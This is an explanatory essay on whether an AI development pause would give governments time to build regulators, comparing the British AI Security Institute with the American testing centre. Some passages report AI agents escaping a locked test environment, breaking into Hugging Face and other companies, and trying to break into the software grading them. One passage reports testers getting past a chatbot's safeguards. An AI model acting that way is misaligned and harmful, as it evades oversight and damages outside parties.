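# Building government regulatory and technical capacity during an AI development pause

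## What a pause is supposed to give regulators

A pause in AI development would halt work on more capable frontier AI, or force it to slow, while existing models stayed in use. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that run on them. Many of the reasons supporters give for a pause concern safety research, but another is that it would give governments time to prepare. Officials would hire engineers, set up licensing and inspection, and enlarge their AI safety institutes (public bodies that test and study advanced models, usually without power to forbid anything), so that a competent regulator would be in place when development resumed.

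The claim is hard to check directly because no government has yet halted frontier AI development. But governments have built regulators for other dangerous technologies, sometimes in a hurry, and in a few cases while the risky work was stopped, as with deepwater drilling in the United States and nuclear power in Japan. Those cases can help show whether regulators lacked time, or whether they lacked money, skilled people, legal authority or political backing.

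### Two open letters

The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme technological risks. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May 2023. The signatories wanted safety protocols for the laboratories and much faster work on governance, beginning with "new and capable regulatory authorities dedicated to AI". They also wanted officials to track powerful systems and large pools of computing power, along with auditing and certification, liability rules and public money for safety research.

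Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the institute conceded that these measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped the pause would help channel the political will to start on them.

Other proposals dropped the fixed end date. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a survey of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, reports that the organisers could not find a participant to argue for a six-month pause. One participant, David Manheim, proposed an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which would approve small systems readily and examine new frontier models for signs of danger. Under this plan, the pause could end once the agency existed.

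Three years later, on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published the second letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) (reported in Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. They wrote that society may need the option to buy time, partly to strengthen oversight, but they did not ask anyone to slow down now. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

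In 2023 the pause was to come before the regulators, but in 2026 the signatories wanted the tools first, so that a slowdown would be possible at all. The later order makes sense. A pause that governments enforce needs regulatory capacity from its first day, because somebody has to know where the large training runs are. Participants in the 2023 debate broadly expected states to find out by monitoring high-performance chips, and a government that can do that already has a fair part of the regulator that the pause was meant to give it time to build. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary on the second letter, thinks that without groundwork, coordination will either fail or happen through much worse mechanisms.

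### The argument in four premises

Neither group of signatories set the argument out in steps. It needs four premises:

1. Governments' capacity to regulate frontier AI lags behind the technology.
2. That capacity grows with calendar time.
3. It would go on growing during a pause.
4. What governments built during the pause would still fit when development resumed.

Few people dispute that governments lag behind AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies setting the pace, compared political institutions beside AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. A pause would let a slow legislature catch up, but one that has not decided whether it wants a regulator may be just as undecided six months later. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (2026),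 described policymakers around the world as stuck on how to manage both safety and innovation, which sounds more like indecision than slowness.

Some kinds of regulatory capacity grow with time. Recruiting an engineer and consulting on a rule each take months, and extra money shortens either only so far. But an agency with neither a statute nor a budget will have no more capacity in month twelve than in month one. Time helps much more once an agency has a mandate, which a pause does not by itself create.

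Whether capacity would keep growing during a pause depends on how the pause affects politics, and predictions about that conflict. In *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky (2023) thought that a moratorium passed by the US legislature with broad public support would probably be good, even if enforcement was weak at first. He expected it to signal how serious the threat was and so speed up work on protective measures, though he had very low confidence in this. (He also disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.) Nora Belrose, in a contribution to the 2023 debate excerpted by Astral Codex Ten, expected the lifting of the pause to become a culture-war issue almost unconnected with the state of safety research. Officials who should be writing licensing rules could then spend their time defending or attacking the pause. A pause could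 also make the danger seem dealt with, and the money could go elsewhere.

The most technical objection to a pause is that progress that would have been gradual would come as a jump when development resumes. Chips would keep improving during a pause on training, and companies could keep buying them, then use them all at once when the ban ended. This is usually called a compute overhang. Karnofsky similarly worried that a temporary ban on large training runs that did not restrict hardware or algorithms might end in "extraordinarily fast progress" and a more intense international race. An agency that had spent the pause building tests for the old models would then face models several steps more advanced.

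A new kind of AI system may set regulators back more than a more capable version of the same kind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to much effect, and he likened research on their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He was writing about safety research, but the argument also applies to regulators. Inspectors who had spent 2023 learning to test chatbots would have had to relearn much of their work for agents that can break into other companies' computers, though their legal powers and salaries would have stayed useful longer than their test suites.

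### What governments would have built anyway

Even if all four premises hold, governments would have built some of the same capacity in those months without a pause, so only the additional capacity counts toward the pause's value.

Suppose a country needs eighteen months to get from the decision to regulate to its first effective inspection, and frontier AI keeps advancing during that time. The first inspectors then face technology that has advanced eighteen months since the decision. A six-month pause reduces this gap to twelve months if the agency is built just as fast. If the pause eases the pressure to act and the legislature loses six months, the first inspection slips to month twenty-four, the technology has again advanced eighteen months, and the pause has gained nothing. Any overhang would then make the pause a net loss. If the pause instead focuses attention and cuts the preparation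 time to fifteen months, the gap shrinks to nine months. These numbers are invented, but the benefit of a real pause also depends on how much it delays AI development compared with how much it delays or speeds up the agency's work.

The AI industry did not pause after the 2023 letter, so the six months that followed offer a little evidence about what happens without a pause. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) opens its account of those months with action by the European Union. Some building of regulatory capacity therefore went on anyway, though the letter may have helped prompt it.

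A pause that prevented alarming AI incidents would do a great deal of good, but it would also remove some of the pressure that might lead governments to act. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and later said that the industry might have to slow down so that society could harden itself. Amodei named the same incident as one of two things that had convinced him to call for slower progress.

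### The five parts of regulatory capacity

Regulatory capacity is a government's ability to make and enforce rules. It consists of legal powers, money, skilled people, technical tools and access, and working procedures.

A pause is supposed to give regulators powers, money and people. In November 2026 Amodei proposed a law for frontier developers under which regulators could block a commercial release, or even training and use inside the company, if they judged the risk unacceptable (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, 2026). Money would pay for expenses such as the computing time that government testers use each time a new model arrives. An agency would also want someone who can read the logs of a large group of AI agents and recognise that they tried to break into the software that was grading them, as Amodei says the agents in the Hugging Face incident did.

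Access is the part that companies control most directly. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each frontier company with roughly an employee's access, and to examine the training process as well as the finished model. Procedures matter once an evaluator finds something. Amodei's essay calls for a well-defined administrative process for blocking models, so that these decisions aren't arbitrary or secret, in a passage quoted by Eli Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

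A regulator needs legal powers, engineers, access to models, money and a settled procedure. Without engineers, an agency has to accept a company's own description of its model. Without legal powers, its engineers can find a dangerous capability but can't stop the company from releasing the model. Without access, they can test only the version the company chooses to hand over, and without enough money they can test only some models. An agency that has all of these but no settled procedure may block a release and then lose in court because nobody can say what standard the developer failed to meet. Staff numbers or budget alone are therefore weak evidence of whether a regulator works.

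Of the five parts, people and procedures would benefit most from the extra months of a pause. Powers and money depend less on time than on whether a legislature will grant them. A pause could help or hurt access, because regulators would have fewer new models to test, but Amodei considers the current ones an almost endless source of insight. Better procedures would still be limited by the science of risk assessment, which no government controls. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks the present state of that science makes contested judgement calls about blocking a model unavoidable. He would still rather the government had the power to block models than leave the decision to the companies.

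### Company, national and international pauses

How much a regulator can get out of a pause depends a good deal on who orders it. An international pause could last longest, because no participant loses ground to another while it holds, but it is also the hardest to get. Lifland wants AI research and development to stop as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then wants the countries to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The reception so far is not encouraging. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) reported that China was calling the campaign a "Cold War tactic".

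A government can enforce a national pause by law, but foreign competition limits how long it can last. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to twelve months. If the United States paused alone and wanted to keep its lead, the pause could give its regulators at most about that much time.

Critics doubt that even those months would go well. Belrose expected the least safety-conscious researchers to move to laboratories in countries without a pause, and legal laboratories to exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. Karnofsky called such outcomes a "partial pause". He particularly feared an honour system in which cautious developers would drop out while others carried on. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy, hardware and algorithms kept improving, and the next president was likely to reverse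 it. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, feared instead that a temporary pause might never end, and pointed to earlier moratoria that became permanent.

Company pauses are the only kind that has happened. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its own model training.

Anthropic followed with a delay of its own. On 30 November 2026, Amodei repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued for slowing down. To improve security and alignment, Anthropic had delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models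 to improve safety* (2026), a CNN report, added that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic also said it would try waiting fourteen days before using a newly trained model for research on the next one.

Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Lifland estimates from his modelling that the pre-training delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks this figure is slightly too low.

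Six weeks gives regulators about a quarter of the six months that the Future of Life Institute had already admitted was too short. The company also chose the terms and can change them. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) reports that Amodei presented the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. According to the article, he thinks self-regulation is not enough because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public, and he wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicines.

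## The UK AI Security Institute: fast hiring without legal powers

Britain began building a team to test frontier AI in June 2023, three months after the first open letter, while the industry kept releasing new models. That team became the AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It now has more than a hundred technical staff who can test the models themselves, but it still can't block a release or require a company to hand over a model.

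The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development surprised even the company heads. His government set up a taskforce, then turned it into the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November. The next government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and added a team on criminal misuse, according to its *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

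Ministers started without a law because, according to a UK Parliament transcript, legislating takes about a year on average in Britain and the next set of models was due within six months. Supporters of a pause would hold back the models until the law was ready. The government instead hired people immediately and left the law until later, and there is still no law more than three years after the taskforce began.

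### Growth of about three people a month

The AI Security Institute published four progress reports in its first year, and its website later gave a larger staff figure.

| Date | Staff and work reported |
|---|---|
| 7 September 2023 | An advisory board and professors from Oxford and Cambridge, eleven weeks after the start |
| 30 October 2023 | A research team with three times its September capacity |
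| 5 February 2024 | 23 more researchers since October; tests of unreleased models under way |
| 20 May 2024 | More than 30 technical staff |
| June 2026 | More than 100 technical staff |

Growing from 30 to 100 in twenty-five months is a rate of about 78 percent a year, or a doubling roughly every fourteen months. The estimate is rough because both figures are minimums and the institute may have passed 100 well before June 2026. However, The New York Times counted only about 100 employees in May 2026, apparently including policy and operations staff.

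The institute added about thirty technical staff in its first eleven months and about seventy in the next twenty-five, a steady rate of just under three a month. At that pace, it could hire about seventeen more people during a six-month pause, before new models arrived.

The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in March 2023 would have ended in late September, when the taskforce was three months old. By then the taskforce had an advisory board and a small research team, but it did not report testing any unreleased model until February 2024.

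### Reconciling the budget figures

Published figures for the institute's budget range from £66 million to £360 million, mainly because some cover one year and others cover several. The institute reports £66 million per financial year. According to a Bloomberg column in Mint, the government gave it £240 million in 2025. That is about 3.6 years of funding at £66 million a year, so it is almost certainly a multi-year settlement that already includes the annual figure.

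The taskforce is usually said to have started in 2023 with £100 million. Adding the £240 million makes £340 million, close to the £360 million The New York Times reported in May 2026. The newspaper gave no breakdown, so the remaining £20 million could be rounding or smaller allocations.

In October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Adding this to the £240 million also gives £360 million, but The New York Times had published its £360 million figure five months earlier. If that figure is right, the new money brings the government's commitments since 2023 to about £480 million.

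Two days before Britain announced the latest funding, governments and companies shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in a widely used programming language, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. The Treasury must have planned the package before then, but the same report mentions months of growing pressure after security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. That pressure probably helped to secure the money.

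### Hiring outside the usual rules

The British civil service must normally fill posts through fair and open competition. Leading AI researchers are used to a much faster process, typically starting work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission, which regulates civil service hiring, can allow exceptions under an existing statute when the needs of the service justify them.

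The institute approached the commission in 2024, and they piloted what the commission calls class approvals. A department normally needs the commission's prior approval for each senior appointment by exception. Under a class approval, the two agree in advance on the type of role and the method of selection, and the department can then appoint people without asking each time. The institute had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on whom it hired. The commission started with a small number of posts, allowed more as its confidence grew, and has since offered the arrangement to other organisations.

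The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists fifteen of these appointments at the institute between April and October 2025, at a pay level the civil service usually reserves for directors. The appointees included research engineers, a head of testing and a chief information security officer. All fifteen appointments were temporary, for 24 months. Someone hired on these terms at the start of a two-year pause would be due to leave just as development resumed.

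The institute could also offer technical experts double the regular civil service salary by counting the cost as research and development, under capital spending, according to *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026). Apart from senior leaders, staff can earn up to £145,000 a year. If a hundred technical staff all earned that much, their salaries would total £14.5 million, about 22 percent of the annual budget. The total budget is therefore unlikely to be what limits pay, though some recruits gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join.

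Several senior recruits had worked for companies the institute tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, who also became the prime minister's AI adviser, previously led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, who lead its research, had between them run teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The institute could also offer researchers early access to unreleased models and priority use of a national computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion.

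Some obstacles remained despite the special hiring rules. Peter Wallich, formerly a senior adviser at the institute, named several in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. Long security checks can keep experts without many years of UK residence out of classified discussions. Rigid promotion structures frustrate staff, and name-blind applications and standardised interview panels can make rare technical skills harder to spot. A pause would help with the security checks, which could continue while AI models were not advancing, but it would not by itself change the promotion and interview rules.

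### Testing with the companies' consent

Even without legal powers, the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, The New York Times reports. One of its teams got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. The institute shares its findings with the companies, which then try to fix the gaps.

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic kept from the public because of its hacking ability. Six days after Anthropic announced the model, the institute published test results showing that Mythos was the first to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a company network. Two days later, according to Farrell, the government wrote to business leaders about the heightened risk.

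The institute's staff can also influence the government from inside. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes a Financial Times report that AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for Burnham when he became prime minister in July 2026. In November the institute's directors warned him by letter that no reliable evidence showed current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham cited the letter to a parliamentary committee and announced an AI cabinet committee that he will chair. A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before had also made the subject hard to ignore.

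The institute can test only the unreleased models that companies choose to share, and the companies also decide how much it learns about how they develop their models. The institute says on its website that it has "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reports that its researchers do not receive information about how top models are trained.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026, with relaxed safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to submit the model to the institute before release, although similar American organisations had access. It was reportedly the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos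 5.1, the FT reports* adds that Anthropic did not explain why, and that British officials feared American laboratories were turning protectionist. TNW had not independently verified the report.

Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked frontier laboratories to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute regained access after 17 days, but they think it can no longer take that access for granted. It is not known whether the White House played any part in the decision on Mythos 5.1. The institute still had its engineers and computers during those 17 days, and hiring more people would not have restored its access.

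### Whether to put the institute on a statutory footing

In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, then a minister, answered that expert regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

A year later, after the Hugging Face break-in, the government was asked in a letter published by UK Parliament whether voluntary commitments from frontier companies were still sufficient. In September 2026, according to Mondaq, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI law, an independent oversight body and a statutory footing for the institute. OpenAI, one of the companies the institute tests, also wanted the institute to play a central role in a new system of AI-specific rules.

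A law putting the institute on a statutory footing might only make it permanent and list its duties, or it might also give the institute a right to demand models or the power to forbid their release. The power to forbid release could harm the institute's present work. Companies can be fairly open with testers who have no power to punish them, but they might share fewer early versions and involve lawyers more often if a bad result could stop a product. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder.

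The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposes separating testing from enforcement. Under its proposals, described in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the institute would supply technical evidence, and a new regulator would have powers to pause high-risk training, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services. Ministers would decide which risks were acceptable. Developers of high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access.

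Keeping the two apart would probably preserve some of the companies' openness, though not all of it, because they would know that test results could reach the regulator. But the events of September weaken the argument for leaving things as they are, since the institute lost access even though it had no powers for companies to fear. A legal right to test models would at least remain if a company became less cooperative, though a law can't easily require engineers to be candid.

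Most of the developers Britain has to deal with are also American. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. A company could respond by keeping a model out of Britain, which would still leave it untested by the institute.

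The clause may have little effect. After Burnham's appearance before MPs in November, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* described the bill as covering essential services, data centres and the reporting of serious attacks, and did not mention inspecting AI developers. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, so access remains voluntary for now.

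The British case is good evidence that governments can build up technical staff without a pause. Britain hired its testers while frontier AI kept advancing, because ministers wanted and paid for them and the civil service regulator was flexible. But the team was small, and licensing and inspecting several companies would take many more people. Similar institutes in other countries may want to hire the same ones.

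Legal powers have been much slower to come. The government estimates that a law takes about a year, and more than three years have passed since the taskforce began, so lack of time can't be the main reason the institute still depends on the companies' consent.

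## The US centre for testing AI models: time or political mandate as the limit

The United States and Britain both announced AI safety institutes around November 2023, and both institutes have worked without a pause in AI development. Three years later, the British one has more than a hundred technical staff. The American one gets $10 million a year from Congress, has an acting director who also runs its parent agency, and has stopped publishing its research. Both had the same amount of time, so comparing them is a fairly direct test of whether the limit was time or mandate, meaning legal authority, a budget and political backing.

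### Three names in three years

The US AI Safety Institute started inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. It had no regulatory powers. By early 2025 it had agreements to test frontier models before release. *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an essay from that time in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls its technical talent outstanding.

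It came close to losing that talent on the first day of Donald Trump's second term. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal employment policy, sent agencies a memo suggesting they consider firing employees on probation. Probation covers new hires and some staff who have recently moved or been promoted, and agencies can dismiss them much more easily than other employees. Nearly everyone at the institute was on probation. The administration later added a paragraph to the memo saying it was not directing agencies to fire these people, and the threat passed.

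Any public body that hires quickly has the same weakness, because most of its staff will be new. If a government doubled the size of an agency during a pause, a hostile successor could reverse much of that growth within the first year or two with little legal difficulty.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick refocused the institute on national security risks and foreign AI, and it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The following month, the administration's AI Action Plan gave the centre a long list of tasks. IFP, a Washington think tank, points out that the plan used "should" rather than "shall" in its instructions to agencies, so nothing in it was binding.

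The centre lost two directors in about three months. According to The Hill, as relayed in PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026), the White House pushed out Collin Burns in April 2026, four days after he started, because of his ties to Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July. The Commerce Department gave no reason, though Fall's appointment had reportedly always been temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head while keeping his main job. The day after Fall resigned, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

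The centre was losing its ability to publish in the same months. An executive order of 2 June directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre. In a letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), Ted Budd, a Republican, cited reports that the centre had orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He welcomed the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible, and pointed to its public work on security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

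By the autumn the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. On 12 October CNA, citing The Information, said the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

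In November, two former officials said in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* that the administration had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political appointees could alter or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Political interference and these benefits could easily occur together.

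Some federal testing now happens elsewhere, so the government can do more than the centre's troubles suggest. The NSA has extensive expertise in computer security. But access to models was uneven outside the centre too. IFP notes that CISA, which helps protect power grids and water systems, still did not have Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release.

### The $10 million and $15 million budgets

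Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The flat budget therefore began under Joe Biden, whose White House was much keener on AI safety.

IFP's figure of $15 million combines the year's $10 million appropriation with half of a $10 million loan to the centre. The loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to government technology. Fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September, which may be why AP, writing in November, gave only the $10 million appropriation.

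IFP also estimated that a limited version of the centre, able to run basic evaluations and write a first set of standards, would cost $26 million a year. A centre that could do everything in the AI Action Plan would cost $84 million, about the price of one F-35 fighter jet. Of the $84 million, $24.6 million would go to developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million to tracking AI progress and running the tests. IFP based these estimates partly on conversations with evaluation organisations and on staffing at the British institute. IFP wants the centre to grow, so it has some reason to estimate high, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman sponsoring the centre's main bill, gave a higher figure. He told a House hearing in July that the true need would be "closer to $100 million a year".

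The budget also gives a rough idea of how many people the centre can employ. IFP puts the full cost of one employee at about $350,000, including benefits and overheads, and adds further percentages for contractors, computing and other costs. On those assumptions, $15 million pays for about 33 people, including support staff, $84 million for about 185, and the $10 million appropriation alone for about 22. The real headcount may differ because the centre could stretch its budget by hiring junior staff or borrowing people from other agencies.

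### How federal hiring limits a technical agency

Pay is the most familiar obstacle. Most federal professionals are on the General Schedule pay scale, whose highest salary in Washington was $195,200 in 2025. IFP thinks the centre would need to pay its scientists and engineers at the top grade or above, and its senior researchers more than the scale allows. Kratsios told the July hearing that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector.

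However, the British institute's pay ceiling of £145,000 is in the same range. Low pay makes recruitment harder for both bodies, so it can't explain much of the difference between them.

Hiring procedure delays the arrival of new staff. For an ordinary post, the agency has to define the job, advertise it, screen and rank the applicants, interview from the resulting list, make an offer and run background checks. The Office of Personnel Management has long aimed for this to take 80 days, and agencies often take longer. But an agency can fill twenty posts in the same 80 days, so the budget, not the procedure, limits how many people it can eventually hire.

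Security clearances can take months more. Staff need them to use intelligence or work on classified tests, and agencies can generally clear only US citizens, which excludes many AI researchers. The June order made clearances more important by classifying the main hacking benchmarks. Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer said in November that outside testing organisations lacked both the capacity and the clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

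Federal law already offers several ways round the ordinary rules:

- Agencies can create special senior scientific and technical posts that pay more than the General Schedule.
- They can appoint people to the "excepted service", which does not use the normal competitive procedure.
- With direct-hire authority, which the Office of Personnel Management can grant for severe shortages or critical needs, they can skip the ranking of applicants.
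- They can borrow staff from other agencies, or from universities and some non-profit bodies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act.

IFP recommends the first two for senior researchers and regards borrowed staff as a stopgap. Kratsios wants experts to serve "tours of duty", which would suit people who don't intend to leave industry for good. A pilot proposed in Congress would bring specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies into CISA, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

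The British institute used similar exceptions, but it had the money to fill the posts. An American manager with $10 million can pay only a few dozen people, even after using every exception on the list.

Burns's dismissal suggests that politics can also limit whom the centre hires. A handful of companies employ most of the people who have worked on frontier models, so an agency that wants such experience has to hire from them. Britain's institute filled several senior posts this way, but in Washington Burns lost his job as director because of his ties to Anthropic. A government that excludes people because their former employer is out of favour will have fewer qualified candidates, even if it has more time to recruit, though there are good reasons to worry about regulators who come from the companies they test.

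### Britain and the United States after three years

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Budget for about 33 people in fiscal 2026, estimated from IFP's costs |
| Annual money | £66 million | $10 million, or $15 million with the loan |
| Power to demand or block models | None | None |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary; interrupted for 17 days in September 2026 | Voluntary |
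| Publication | Continues to publish test results | Stopped in 2026 |

AP puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The gap is even wider when the budgets are measured as shares of public spending. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's share.

Neither body has legal powers, so these can't explain their difference in size. A change of government alone can't explain it either. Both countries changed their governing party after 2023, and both new governments renamed the institute they inherited, but the British government then gave its institute £240 million.

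The American centre has one advantage in that most of the companies are American. The Mythos 5.1 episode showed how much that can matter, whatever the centre's size or skill.

### Would more time have helped?

The American centre's appropriation did not grow at all in three years, a period six times as long as the pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023. If lack of time had been the limit, the centre should have grown a good deal over those years, even if AI developed faster.

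The government could also have found money without waiting for Congress. NIST has an account of about $1.1 billion for its laboratories, and IFP says roughly 70 percent of it is flexible. Raising the centre's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take about 9 percent of the flexible part. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off investments, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. Officials had reasons to refuse, because taking money from other laboratories would have harmed their work. But those reasons concerned priorities, and a pause would not have changed them.

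Defenders of a pause can answer that a mandate takes time to form too. Voters have to notice a problem, politicians have to agree on what they want, and a legislature has to find time to act. The events of 2026 support part of this. In September, senators from both parties were working on an AI safety bill, prompted largely by an Anthropic researcher's resignation (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Six days later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to legislate before the November elections had essentially gone. Political will had appeared within weeks, but Congress had too little time to act on it. A pause of a year or more would at least have covered the election and the start of the next Congress.

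But the political will came from AI agents breaking into companies and an insider's public warning, and a pause would probably have made such events rarer. In the calmer years before 2026, Congress kept renewing the same $10 million.

Testing can build support for regulation. Hyperdimensional describes a circular problem in AI policy, in which businesses don't know how to comply with vague rules, and lawmakers can't write precise ones because nobody has worked out how to measure what they want. A testing body can supply the measurements and also give politicians reasons to act. Budd used the centre's published work on Chinese models to argue for keeping the centre active, and in Britain a letter from the institute's directors preceded the prime minister's new cabinet committee on AI. If testing builds a mandate this way, a pause could help even a weak agency by giving it time to study existing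 models thoroughly and tell people what it found.

This only works if people outside the agency see the findings. The June order lets the NSA's director decide when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers, and the centre's own reports have stopped. More months of unpublished testing might persuade the few officials with access, but would do little to persuade voters or most members of Congress.

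If the centre got the money, a shortage of skilled people would make time a more important limit. With $84 million from Congress, the centre would need to hire around 130 more technical staff. At the British pace that would take nearly four years, so a six-month pause would cover only a small part of it. Better pay or more special hiring authority might speed up hiring, but the US, Britain and AI companies would be competing for some of the same people.

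Time would also help with the tests, because IFP expects them to need a lot of engineering at first and then run for many years before needing major updates. A pause might let the centre get the heaviest work done. IFP's expectation seems optimistic for tests of AI agents, since there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents behave in real use. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told AP that older methods check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and can miss a serious mistake made along the way.

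The American centre was limited by its lack of a political mandate long before it was limited by time or talent. It never had enough money to find out how quickly it could hire. Britain's experience suggests that a funded centre would soon run short of people to hire, and a pause would then help it much more than in any year since 2023. But two countries are a small sample, and British ministers took an unusual personal interest in their institute.

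Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI risks. Tying the pause to the agency's mandate in this way would give AI companies a strong reason to want the agency set up quickly. People who want the pause to last would have a strong reason to delay it, and could object to every budget and nominee.

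### Funding bills and the November election

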